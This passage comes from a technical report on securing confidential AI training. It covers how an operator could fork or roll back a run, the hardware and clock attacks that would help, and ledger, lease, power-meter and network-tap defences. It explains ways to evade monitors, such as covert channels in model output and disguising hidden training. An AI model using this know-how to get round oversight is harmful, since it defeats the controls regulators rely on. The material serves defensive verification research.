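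The key service could restrict the second group by accepting only listed GPUs. The list could be exact because every GPU has a unique identity key from the factory. But the operator needs spare GPUs to replace broken ones, and it could report working GPUs as broken and use them for the copy. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the operator of an attested cluster can similarly report some of the devices in a run and conceal others.

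A single set of GPUs may even be enough. The operator could stop the original run, claiming it needed maintenance, start the second group on the same machines, and later resume the original. This would work even if the checkpoint keys were tied to particular machines. The monitor would see a gap in the log but not what happened during it. Long or frequent gaps would slow the official run enough to attract attention, but an operator who only wanted to use the model for a few hours could probably pass off the gap as an ordinary outage.

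An operator could therefore fork a run easily to use a copy, but less easily to continue training at full speed. The memory and time estimates are based on published measurements, but nobody has reported trying to hide a second group of enclaves in a real cluster.

### What reaches the monitor

Confidential computing deliberately isolates customers from one another, which also helps conceal a second copy. In Yin and Wang's test, each of the two customers could detect only its own two GPUs. A monitor inside one group could likewise verify everything its own group did and still have no information about a group on the other half of the server.

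The approved program determines whether the second group can run without a monitor. If the program only writes a log, the operator can discard the second group's log. If the program requires a monitor that runs in an enclave on the operator's machines, the operator can clone the monitor too. The second monitor will check the second group correctly, but the operator can block the address to which it sends its findings.

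The premise fails if the program needs regular fresh permission to keep running from an independent party that tracks every group. The second group must then either contact that party and reveal itself, or halt. A monitor could also look for the second group outside the enclaves, for example in the building's power use.

Calling an attested run "monitored" is therefore too vague. If a regulator only reads a log at the end of each week, the operator can still run a second group. A monitor that grants permission for only a few minutes at a time may prevent this.

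### What the operator would gain

Even a successful fork might not give the operator readable weights. It could have three different outcomes, depending on which versions of the program the key service accepts.

If the service accepts only the current program, the operator gets a clone that can run only approved code, and the weights remain encrypted outside the enclaves. If that program only trains and saves encrypted checkpoints, the operator gains another set of files it cannot open. It could still try several versions of the training data from the same checkpoint and show the monitor only the best result. If the program also answers questions, the operator can use the model without leaving a record that the monitor will read. A filter against harmful requests would still work, but a limit on suspicious attempts would restart in every clone, as in the PIN example.

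A duplicate under an older approved version of the program would be more dangerous. Suppose version 2 has a weaker filter than version 3. If the key service still accepts version 2, the operator can use it to open even the newest checkpoint. If the service has dropped version 2, the operator may be able to restore an earlier copy of the service's list of approved versions that still includes it. Sealing with SGX's security version numbers would keep version 2 from opening checkpoints saved by version 3, but not those saved by version 2 itself.

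The operator can also reinstall old firmware on the GPU, but the GPU's attestation includes measurements of the firmware, which a verifier can compare with a list of accepted values. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat earlier versions as insecure as soon as a fixed one exists. Checks may be less strict in practice. Schambach and colleagues had to skip some of the GPU's measurements in their tests because their verification software did not recognise them.

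A fork alone does not expose plaintext weights outside an enclave, which would be the worst outcome. Every member of the second group still has to attest that it is running approved code, and approved code should never export the weights unencrypted. To extract them, the operator would also need another way in, such as a flaw in the program or the virtual machine, or an attack on the hardware.

Rollback can supply that flaw if an older approved version contains a known way to break in. The operator can start the second group with that version, attest it correctly and then break into the virtual machine. Doing so also defeats the GPU's protection because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure it. Among attacks that use only software, this attack is probably the most realistic route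 from a fork to stolen weights. It works only if someone forgot to withdraw approval from the old version or the operator can undo the withdrawal.

### What rollback could undo

An operator can also benefit from old state without running two groups. Rollback could reverse four kinds of decision that a developer or regulator might rely on:

- **A deletion.** Suppose an agreement requires the operator to delete a checkpoint. Nobody can prove that the operator has kept no copy of the encrypted files, so an effective deletion has to destroy the key. If an enclave keeps that key in a sealed file, an older version of the file brings the key back, and the copied checkpoint becomes usable again.
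- **A revocation.** A key service may record that it no longer trusts a machine, a user or a version of the program. Restoring an earlier record restores their access.
- **A compute quota.** If the training program keeps count of the operations it has performed, an old file restores the part of the quota it has already used. Clones can each spend the remainder without any old file.
- **A safety update.** An older program may apply weaker rules. An older checkpoint may also contain a model that has not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests, even if the program that loads it is current.

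An early user of PALÆMON wanted to protect a limit on trained models from rollback, which is a close precedent for the quota example. For deletions, revocations and safety updates, published attacks show that operators can restore comparable records in other services. That such attacks could be used against a frontier run is still an inference.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a stricter form of quota in which the chip itself enforces a licence. A regulator signs a licence for a certain amount of computation on one particular chip. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows down until it receives another licence. Each licence has a higher number than the previous one, and the chip rejects numbers it has already passed.

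This prevents reuse only if the chip retains the last number through every restart. If the operator uses up licence 8 and then resets the chip's memory to the moment before it accepted that licence, the chip will accept licence 8 again and allow the same amount of work again. The count of work done under the current licence needs the same protection, or the operator could reset it before it reaches the limit. A clone on another chip would not help, because the licence names the chip it is valid for.

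### Attacks on the hardware

A training operator often owns the building as well as the machines, and can open a server and connect equipment to it. The main processor encrypts an enclave's data before storing it in the server's memory modules, but several attacks published since 2024 show that current designs do not fully protect the encrypted data against an attacker with physical access to those modules.

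BadRAM changes a small configuration chip so that a memory module reports more capacity than it has. Two addresses then lead to the same place in memory, and an attacker can use one to get around the restrictions on the other. The attacker can then record encrypted contents and put them back later. BadRAM used this to make an AMD enclave attest to code it was not running. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory at startup. Battering RAM gets past such checks with a small device between the processor and the memory module. The device behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses afterwards, and it works against both Intel and AMD enclaves.

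These attacks undermine an assumption behind many defences against forks, which is that an enclave must restart to return to an earlier state. Ephemeral identities work because a restart destroys the enclave's key, but an operator who can restore parts of a running enclave's memory may be able to roll it back without restarting it or changing its key. Other members of the group would not notice. No published attack has done this to a training run, and coordinating it across thousands of machines would be difficult. A key service that runs on one or two machines would be an easier target.

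TEE.fail extracts the keys that sign attestations. It records the traffic between the processor and modern memory modules, where the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, and the patterns in that traffic reveal the keys. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. The researchers showed that this could also defeat attestation for work that supposedly runs on protected NVIDIA GPUs.

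An operator with a stolen attestation key could obtain the plaintext weights without forking the run, and a fork alone would not reveal them. It could present a false attestation to the key service, receive the checkpoint key and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. If one key opens the whole checkpoint, the operator needs only one fake machine. Splitting the checkpoint among many keys would force the operator to present more fake machines, but it might be able to use one stolen attestation key for all of them unless the key service limited how many times it accepted the same hardware identity.

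The GPU's memory is harder to reach because it sits in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues exclude direct probing of it from their threat model, since an attacker would have to open the package and would probably destroy the chip. The packaging protects the weights while they are on the GPU, but not the keys and data that pass through the virtual machine's memory.

How much these attacks matter depends on what the operator risks by using them. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages may deter a rogue employee, but considers some physical attacks relatively easy for a state that wants to evade a treaty. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish operators who want to avoid discovery from those who don't care. An operator who fears inspection might prefer a fork, which requires no altered hardware and can look like an ordinary restart. Better enclosures could make physical tampering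 more difficult or easier to notice, but O'Gara and colleagues consider them an open research problem. Most existing protection was designed for small, low-power devices, while an AI chip uses hundreds of watts and needs a tamper-resistant enclosure that can also release the heat.

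## Tying a training run to one line of checkpoints

A fork can look like an ordinary restart because the key service has no record of which checkpoint is the latest or whether another group is already running. A ledger could supply both facts. The design below combines published mechanisms, but it has not been deployed, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

The checkpoints stay in ordinary storage, each encrypted under its own key. The ledger holds only a short record of each one, much as Angel and colleagues have an application record a hash of its state. The record contains the training step, the version of the training program, a hash of the checkpoint and a hash of the list of members' public keys. Each member is an enclave with an ephemeral identity, so a machine that restarts needs a new place on the list.

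The key service also runs in an enclave. It derives all the checkpoint keys from a secret it holds, and only it can sign valid ledger entries.

### Starting a group and saving its work

Suppose the latest entry records checkpoint 400 and the group has lost power. A new group starts as follows:

1. The new machines attest to the key service and send it their public keys.
2. The key service reads the latest entry with a fresh random number, so the operator cannot substitute an older one.
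3. It confirms that the previous group no longer has permission to run.
4. It appends a start entry that names checkpoint 400, the program version and the new list of members.
5. Once it has proof that the ledger accepted this entry, it releases the key for checkpoint 400 to the machines on the list.
6. Each machine loads its part of the checkpoint and checks it against the recorded hash.

To save checkpoint 401, the members write their encrypted parts to storage and send the hashes to the key service. The key service checks that the members belong to the group in the latest start entry, then appends the new record.

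The operator gains nothing by cloning the key service, because only one copy can append a start entry at the next free position. The other has to reread the ledger, which shows that a group is already running.

Each machine hashes only its own part of the checkpoint. The key service combines these hashes in a tree whose top hash covers them all. A restarting machine can then verify its own part without reading the rest, and the operator cannot combine parts from different steps.

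If the power fails after the members write checkpoint 401 but before the ledger records it, the next group starts from checkpoint 400, so an honest operator loses one interval of work.

### What the ledger would cost

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes of saved state per weight in a typical training run. Two bytes hold the weight as the model uses it, and the other twelve hold a more precise copy and two optimizer statistics. A model with a trillion weights therefore has a 14-terabyte checkpoint.

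Real checkpoints are close to this. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained a model with 102 billion weights. Each checkpoint was 1,295 gigabytes, or about 12.7 bytes per weight. Lower-precision methods need less. *M+Adam* (2026) lists variants that keep six to eight bytes per weight.

A checkpoint's size hardly matters to the ledger, which stores only the hash. Saving a checkpoint every 30 minutes produces 1,440 in 30 days. Nimble took about 30 milliseconds to append an entry when it used Azure's storage service, so appending all 1,440 would take about 43 seconds. Training could continue during each append, as long as nobody relied on the new checkpoint before the ledger had accepted it.

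Thirty minutes is a fairly short interval by current standards. Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). In Lablup's cluster, the typical interval ranged from 81.5 to 199 minutes, depending on the phase of training, and each save took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds. An extra 30 milliseconds would be negligible by comparison. Start entries would also add little, since the cluster ran 224 multi-machine sessions in 73 days, about three a day.

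Hashing and encrypting the data would cost more than the ledger itself, but confidential training needs encrypted checkpoints anyway.

### One entry per checkpoint

Between checkpoints, the current weights exist only in the enclaves' memory, which the operator cannot roll back. So the group needs proof of freshness only when it loads data from outside the enclaves.

With ten-second steps, a 30-day run that appended an entry for every training step would need 259,200 entries, and the appends would take only 0.3 percent of the time. But most of those entries would describe states that nobody had saved. After a power cut, the latest entry might name step 10,450 when the latest checkpoint file came from step 10,300, and a rule that allowed resuming only from the latest entry would stop the run permanently.

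Some training systems also make frequent partial checkpoints in memory. The system by Han and colleagues keeps recent changes in each machine's memory and in a neighbour's, and writes complete checkpoints to remote storage less often. If the copies stay inside protected memory, they need no ledger entries. A restarted member can get its part from a neighbour that never stopped, if both are on the current list. If the machines keep these copies in ordinary memory to save space, the operator can replay them, so the group has to check them against hashes that a surviving member holds.

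Recording only checkpoints still lets the operator cut the power just before a save and make the group repeat the last half hour of training, perhaps with different data. The start entries show how often the group restarts, but not why.

A compute quota needs more care because, after a crash, the count would omit any operations since the last checkpoint. The key service could deduct each interval's compute from the quota before the group begins it, so that a crash wastes quota instead of restoring it. If the training program also answers questions, any limit on suspicious requests needs the same treatment.

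### A duplicate that is already running

The ledger controls which group can load a checkpoint and which can save one, but it cannot remove weights from the memory of a group that has already loaded them.

The operator can still disconnect a whole group of enclaves and report a power failure. Once a replacement group has started, the old group can no longer record a checkpoint, but it can keep training or answering questions if its program never checks for a replacement.

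Hardware failures would soon end a large duplicate, because it could not reload after a crash. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. A small duplicate would last much longer. Lablup's 60-server run ended abnormally about every 56 hours. If those failures were spread evenly across the servers, a single server would run for about 140 days between failures. One server can hold a trillion-weight model for answering questions, as the previous section calculated.

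A machine that has left the group may not look idle or suspicious. Lablup found that its operators kept doubtful servers out of the main run by giving them small jobs of their own. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. A hidden copy could run on servers that the operator had officially set aside this way.

### Permission that expires

A lease closes most of this gap. It gives a group permission to run for a limited time, say ten minutes, and the group has to stop if it cannot renew the lease.

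The key service cannot tell a crashed group from a disconnected one. As *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* explains, starting a replacement immediately risks running two groups at once, while waiting for an answer could block recovery forever. An expiry time limits the wait to a fixed period.

In that system, software inside each enclave checks its lease at least once a second and before any system call that could release a result. If the lease has expired, the program pauses. It resumes if the lease server renews the lease and terminates if another instance has taken it over.

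The server also waits after a lease expires before granting a new one. If clocks may be wrong by up to ε seconds and an enclave checks its lease every P seconds, the server waits 2ε + P seconds. If ε and P are both one second, a lease that ends at 12:10:00 blocks a replacement until 12:10:03.

For a training run, the members would check the lease before each step and before each answer. Ten-minute leases would need at least 4,320 renewals in 30 days, still a trivial load. A replacement group might have to wait ten minutes after a real power failure, but it could fetch the encrypted files in the meantime. Restarts were already slow in Lablup's cluster, where loading checkpoints and data took 33 minutes on average.

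Shorter leases give a duplicate less time to run but make the training run more dependent on the key service. If the service is down for longer than one lease, thousands of GPUs sit idle. A group whose lease expires pauses with its weights still in memory, so it loses no work unless a replacement has started.

Each member's ephemeral key should also expire. Its certificate would be valid only as long as the lease, and the other members would refuse connections from a machine whose certificate had expired. This removes machines that have left the list. It also stops an old group from using outside services even if the group's clocks are wrong, because the key service checks the expiry against its own clock. But members of an isolated duplicate can still check one another's certificates only against their own clocks.

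### A clock the operator cannot slow

If the operator slows a group's clock to half speed, a 10-minute lease lasts 20 minutes. If the operator can keep setting the clock back, the lease never expires.

*T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) describes how an operator could do this to an SGX enclave. The enclave can read a counter in the processor that advances at a steady rate, but the operator can interrupt the enclave, set the counter back and then resume the enclave. On a virtual machine, the operator can also change how fast the counter appears to advance. A TPM has its own clock, but the reading passes through the operator's software, which can delay it until after the lease has expired.

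Even a correct reading can be too old by the time the enclave acts on it. The enclave might check its lease with one second left, and the operator might then pause it for an hour. When the enclave resumes, it releases an answer based on an hour-old check.

T-Lease counts only periods in which nothing interrupted the enclave, and uses instructions of known duration to test the counter's rate. It also ties each check to the action that follows, so an interruption between the two cancels the action. Most of the applications that Trach and colleagues tested slowed down by no more than 5 percent. The holder of a lease must treat it as expired no later than the grantor does, so a group should count its ten minutes from when it sends the request. If it counted from when the reply arrived, the operator could extend the lease by delaying the reply.

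A later approach compares clocks across several machines. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could make one clock in an earlier system, Triad, lose 93 milliseconds every second without detection. At that rate, a ten-minute lease would last about eleven minutes. In the paper's own system, frequent checks against other machines and an outside time server kept the attacked clock within 130 microseconds of the correct time, but the attack made that clock unavailable 40 percent of the time.

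TriHaRd assumes that a hostile operator controls fewer than half of the machines, so it does not suit a cluster with a single owner. Confidential virtual machines are a better starting point. Bettinger and colleagues explain that Intel TDX detects when the hypervisor shifts the clock, and that AMD SEV-SNP has an optional clock that the hypervisor cannot change.

A limit on work would avoid the need for a clock inside the group, so the operator would gain nothing by slowing one. The key service could permit 100 more training steps, or 1,000 answers, after which the program would need a new signed permit that includes a fresh random number. A disconnected group could still save its remaining allowance and use it after the replacement had started. However, the operator would gain at most one allowance from each takeover, and each takeover would appear in the ledger.

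### Restores that training needs

A rule that only the latest checkpoint may be loaded would make many real runs impossible. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports on a model with 120 billion weights whose checkpoint at step 3,009 was unreadable because of an error in saving one part. The next stage of training started from step 2,909 instead. Under this rule, the key service would have released only the key to the unreadable checkpoint.

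Sudden jumps in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, are a more common reason to return to an earlier checkpoint. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team that trained Google's PaLM saw roughly 20 of these spikes. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. *K2-V2* (2025) describes branches that its team abandoned after wide spikes.

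The most detailed record comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), whose largest model has 375 billion weights. The team usually responded to a spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases it went further back. At one point the team resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and the run got past the problem only after they went back to a checkpoint 500 steps earlier. Another spike required going back 3,500 steps.

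An observer who treated every restore as an attack would therefore have raised dozens of false alarms. But an operator who controls the storage can exploit the need for restores by destroying the newest checkpoint and then asking permission to load an older one. The ledger has to allow restores, record who approved them, and ensure that the abandoned group stops.

### Rollback as a step forward

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents Rebound, a system that does this for software releases. Most defences against rollback reject every old state, but Rebound lets an authorised person restore one by adding a new entry that points to the old content, so the history itself never goes backwards.

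The same method would work for checkpoints. Suppose group G has saved checkpoint 412 when its loss jumps, and the developer wants to return to 400:

| Entry | Event | Checkpoint a new group may load |
|---|---|---|
| 906 | Group G saves checkpoint 412 | 412 |
| 907 | Developer restores checkpoint 400 and gives a reason | 400 |
| 908 | Group H starts after G's lease has ended | 400 |
| 909 | Group H saves checkpoint 413 | 413 |

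The key service still follows only the latest entry, but that entry can now refer to older weights. An operator who restarts the machines without entry 907 gets checkpoint 412.

Rebound also permanently marks versions that nobody may restore. The trusted program that approves changes checks for this mark before it accepts a rollback. A developer could mark a checkpoint that an agreement requires it to delete, or an old version of the training program. Restoring weights should not also restore the program that produced them, so entry 907 would combine the old checkpoint with the current program version.

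The list of available versions needs protection too. Burke and colleagues describe an attack in which the operator shows an administrator an old list with its genuine old seal, and the administrator chooses a version that has since lost its approval. Rebound prevents this by covering the versions, the named snapshots and the log of decisions with one hash and sealing that hash with the current value of a monotonic counter. After a crash it raises the counter by two, which invalidates any half-finished change the operator had prepared for the next value.

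A dishonest administrator can still order a harmful restore, but cannot hide it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three people to approve sensitive actions, and leave the choice of policy to others. For training, the policy would have to be partly automatic, because it would be impractical to ask a regulator to approve forty restores for the same loss spike. The key service might allow restores that go back up to 5,000 steps without approval, and require a second signature for anything older. Every *K2-Horizon* restore described above would fit within that limit.

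Restoring a software release took about 20 seconds in total, of which Rebound added less than a second. With a history of 100 releases, each operation took between half a second and one second per object. A checkpoint under a single hash would count as one object, so even a full second every 30 minutes would take less than 0.06 percent of the running time. The tests did not include training runs, and Rebound does not limit how many machines run the restored version, so the leases have to enforce that limit.

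Deliberate branches can use the same records. If a developer wants to try two learning rates from checkpoint 400, each experiment gets its own lease, its own connection to the monitor, and its own ledger, whose first entry points to that checkpoint. The run then has two histories, but both are visible. The rule changes from one group per run to one group per registered branch.

### Protecting the disks around the run

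The ledger can detect an outdated checkpoint but cannot replace one that the operator has destroyed. It also covers only programs adapted to use it. A training run depends on many other programs, such as the database that lists experiments.

*Rollbaccine* protects the disk of a confidential virtual machine without changing the programs that run on it. It sits beneath the file system, copies every write to one or more backup machines and stores hashes in protected memory to verify the data. When a program asks for confirmation that data is safely on disk, Rollbaccine waits for the backups before confirming. It copies all other writes in the background, since an ordinary disk could also lose those in a crash.

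A machine that restarts receives a new identity and repairs its disk from the most up-to-date backup. To survive f failures, Rollbaccine needs between f + 1 and 2f + 1 machines. Two are therefore enough for one failure, but with only two, the service stops until someone replaces the failed machine.

Rollbaccine reduced the performance of a PostgreSQL database, the Hadoop file system and a simulated web server by at most 19 percent. A simulated mail server, which constantly requires confirmation from the disk, lost 71 percent of its throughput. Nobody reports testing Rollbaccine on training checkpoints. It would have to send another 14 terabytes across the network for each checkpoint, or about 20 petabytes over the 30-day run. It therefore seems better suited to the smaller databases. If the operator attacks every machine at once, Rollbaccine detects the attack but has no intact copy to recover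 from, so the service stops.

### Recovering the ledger itself

A ledger that stops permanently after a large power failure would be hard to accept for a training run that has taken months. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to recover. It separates the operators, who run the machines, from a consortium whose members govern the service.

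If a majority of the machines fail together, an operator can start a new service from a single surviving copy of the ledger. That copy may lack the latest entries. The new service therefore has a new public identity, from which every user can tell that a recovery has happened and that the state may be old. The members vote on a proposal that names both the old and new identities.

The framework splits the recovery key for the private data into shares, one for each member, and needs a set number of shares to reconstruct the key. With five shares and a threshold of three, an operator who holds two cannot recover the data alone.

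In a training run, the shares might belong to the developer, the cloud provider, a regulator and outside auditors. Before approving a recovery, these holders would need to know how much of the ledger was missing. A recovered copy that ended 100 entries early could lack the record of a restore or of the withdrawal of an unsafe program version. The framework issues signed receipts that anyone can check offline, so a monitor could keep the most recent one and refuse to approve a ledger that did not include the entry it covers.

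The old group's lease must also expire before the new service releases any keys. If the lease records are missing, the members have to wait out the longest lease the old service could have granted.

### Who runs the ledger

An operator that owns every machine in the ledger can reset them all, as it could with ROTE. Even if the ledger stops after the reset, as Nimble would, whoever can approve a new ledger decides which checkpoint counts as the latest.

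The operator should therefore have neither a quorum of the ledger's machines nor enough recovery shares to act alone. With five machines and a quorum of three, it might run two while three other organisations run one each. The operator would then need at least one of them to obtain a valid entry, and the three together could keep the ledger running without the operator. As with Nimble, the ledger's identity must also be fixed in the attested program that relies on it, which here is the key service.

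The distance between these organisations would not matter much. Even ROTE's slowest long-distance updates, which took 1.4 seconds, would take up less than 0.1 percent of a 30-minute interval.

The outside machines should also be kept outside the operator's buildings, because the operator could tamper with hardware housed there. Stolen attestation keys could make fake ledger machines look genuine, so the key service should require a named outsider's signature before accepting any change in the ledger's membership. Moving the key service to an outside site would protect its secrets from physical attack but would not stop training machines from presenting forged attestations.

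## Evidence of a forked run from outside the enclaves

Ledgers and leases restrain an operator only while the hardware, the approved program and the key service all work as intended. An outside verifier, such as a regulator or a rival state, may not want to rely on any of them, since a stolen attestation key could let the operator start a second group that no ledger records. But a second group needs chips and power, and the operator has to get something useful out of it. The chips, the power and the use all leave traces that a verifier could look for without trusting the enclaves.

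### Adding up the cluster's work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting, a method in which the verifier estimates how much computing a cluster did and compares it with what the declared jobs needed. If the two amounts nearly match, no large job is missing from the declarations.

The simplest version counts hours of chip use. Electricity meters show which accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) were active and for how long. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared jobs explain:

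hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and large training runs commonly reach about 50 percent. The verifier has to estimate the true figure, which the operator knows.

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 accelerators trains a model for 90 days, using 900,000 accelerator-days. The operator could fork the run to train a branch on different data, or to keep a copy that only answers queries. If the model has a trillion weights at 16 bits each, the copy takes up 2 terabytes and needs at least 11 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

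| | Training branch | Copy that answers queries |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 500 | 11 |
| Days in use | 10 | 90 |
| Accelerator-days | 5,000 | 990 |
| Share of the 90-day total | 0.56% | 0.11% |
| Share of the cluster while running | 5% | 0.11% |

In practice, the copy would need a few more accelerators, because answering queries also takes working memory. Storing each weight in one byte would roughly halve the number of accelerators.

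Neither fork would be noticeable over the whole run. If the verifier assumes a utilisation of 50 percent and the operator achieves 50.3 percent, the declared training finishes early enough to fit in the entire branch. Ordinary variation is larger than this difference. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that the speed of its Llama 3 run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

Shorter accounting periods make the branch easier to detect. The branch uses 5 percent of the cluster during its ten days, so a verifier who did the accounting every ten days might notice it if the estimates were accurate to within a few percent. The query copy uses 0.11 percent however short the period is. Compute accounting could therefore catch a full-size duplicate and perhaps the branch, but not the copy. Baker and colleagues designed it to detect undeclared work on thousands of chips over several months,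 and the branch and the copy are both smaller than that.

The operator can also inflate the declared work by claiming to have run the same job twice, or by submitting code with extra calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicate jobs and inspecting the code for useless steps, and think the second check would be harder. Searching for duplicates is also difficult for training runs, because honest teams often return to an old checkpoint and repeat hundreds of steps. An operator could declare a repeat that never took place and use the time to run a branch.

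### Measuring what each chip does

With a power meter on each server, the verifier can check an operator's claim that a server is broken. If the supposedly broken server draws full power for a week, the verifier has good reason to inspect it. An operator hiding a fork would do better to disguise it as permitted work.

In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested whether methods for classifying a chip's work withstand deliberate disguise. Two later studies have started testing this.

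For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to GPU hardware with a sensor outside the chip. A statistical model learned the current patterns of idling and inference (running a finished model to answer queries), then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When hidden training alternated with declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

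The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that frequency 10,000 accelerators would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method also requires the verifier to record normal work as a reference. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

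A single power meter for the whole building might be enough to detect training. In most large runs, all the chips work through each step together, so the building's power use has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for that rhythm in simulated power data. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The only effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. It hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more computation to produce a model of the same quality.

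Both studies looked for training hidden among inference. That matches a branch running on machines the operator has declared idle or serving customers, but not one running beside its parent in a cluster that is supposed to be training, with the same program and a similar rhythm. Neither method would flag the query copy, because inference is permitted and power draw does not show who is sending the queries.

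### Recording what leaves the building

The operator may also need to get results out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. Each tap hashes the passing data and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. The verifier later selects some hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared jobs to check that they produce the same traffic.

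An operator could try to hide messages in the technical fields of each data packet or in the timing between packets. The proposed device therefore overwrites those fields and sends packets on a fixed schedule. The operator and the verifier together generate any random values it needs. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

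The operator could still hide the most information in the text that the model produces for customers. Rerunning a model can give slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and the operator can use them to carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this hidden channel carries 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs used only to serve customers, it would carry 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

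At the same rate per chip, the cluster of 10,000 accelerators would leak 2 megabits per second. Leaking the 2 terabytes of weights would take about 93 days, while leaking a thousand-word answer of roughly 6 kilobytes would take about a fortieth of a second. The taps would thus make it slow to steal the weights but would barely limit someone who only wanted answers from the copy. That person could hide questions in ordinary customer requests, because the design does not limit hidden information coming in. A cluster that only trained models would leak less because it would send out far less text. More exact reruns would also reduce the leak.

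Some results take only a few bits to send. For example, an operator who had trained eight branches could report which did best in three bits by choosing when a connection appears to fail.

The operator may not need to send anything out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their taps prevent the removal of covert work's results but do not directly prevent the work itself. For example, a hidden copy could generate training data for the official run, and the benefit would later leave the building in the declared model.

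Taps could provide better evidence if the operator wanted to continue the run elsewhere, because a full checkpoint of about 14 terabytes would have to cross the monitored cables. The operator could call it a backup, but the verifier would know that a large encrypted file had left and could ask where it was stored.

Enclaves also make the taps' recordings harder to decrypt. When a connection stays encrypted all the way to the servers, the tap records only encrypted data, and Cankaya and colleagues expect the operator to store the keys for later audits. If the connection ends inside an enclave, the operator doesn't have those keys, so the approved program would have to save them for the verifier.

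Nobody has demonstrated the complete device in hardware. A Python simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites packet fields at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Proving where the weights came from

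A verifier could also ask the operator to prove how it produced a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that developers keep a training transcript of the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training that followed and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Repeating a random selection of these segments takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

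Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests that take less computation and can cover every segment. One relies on models doing unusually well on data they have just seen. If the transcript gives the wrong data for a segment, the next checkpoint won't show this effect. Another test sets the starting weights and the order of the data with a random seed computed partly from the data, so the developer can't design a convenient dataset afterwards. The tests take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried them on language models with up to a billion weights.

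One tested attack resembles a fork. The developer trains two models, A and B, and submits a transcript that begins with A's checkpoints and ends with B's. This "gluing" hides the data from B's early training. In the experiment, gluing produced a sudden jump in the weights, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from A's last segments. Two branches that had only just separated would differ much less, so a jump between them would probably be harder to notice.

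*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines transcripts with a ledger. The developer records a hash of the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the training data). A random draw that the developer cannot predict then selects the segments to repeat. If a fraction s of the segments is fake and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With 10 percent fake segments and ten checks, at most 35 percent of dishonest runs should pass. In the tests, 31 to 49 percent passed, mostly because the random draws happened to miss the fake segments. Raising the chance of detection to 95 percent would take 29 checks.

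These models had 100,000 to 500,000 weights, so a trillion-weight model is at least two million times as large. Verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, because the verifier trained a reference model for comparison. The spot-checks themselves took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. Nguyen and colleagues did not implement the ledger.

Zero-knowledge proofs could make such checks possible, because they convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, such as weights or data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that a developer record hashes of intermediate results at every training step. An auditor would then choose steps at random, and the developer would prove that it had calculated them correctly. The paper estimates that this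 would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working version would take about three years.

The proposal has thirteen open problems. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a model with even a million weights. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are increasingly important in leading systems.

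### A second branch with an equally valid history

Even if the operator proved that every step from the initial weights to the final model was genuine, a branch that left the run at checkpoint 400 would not affect the proof. The official run still went from checkpoint 400 to 401 as declared, and its transcript does not depend on what another group did with the same checkpoint.

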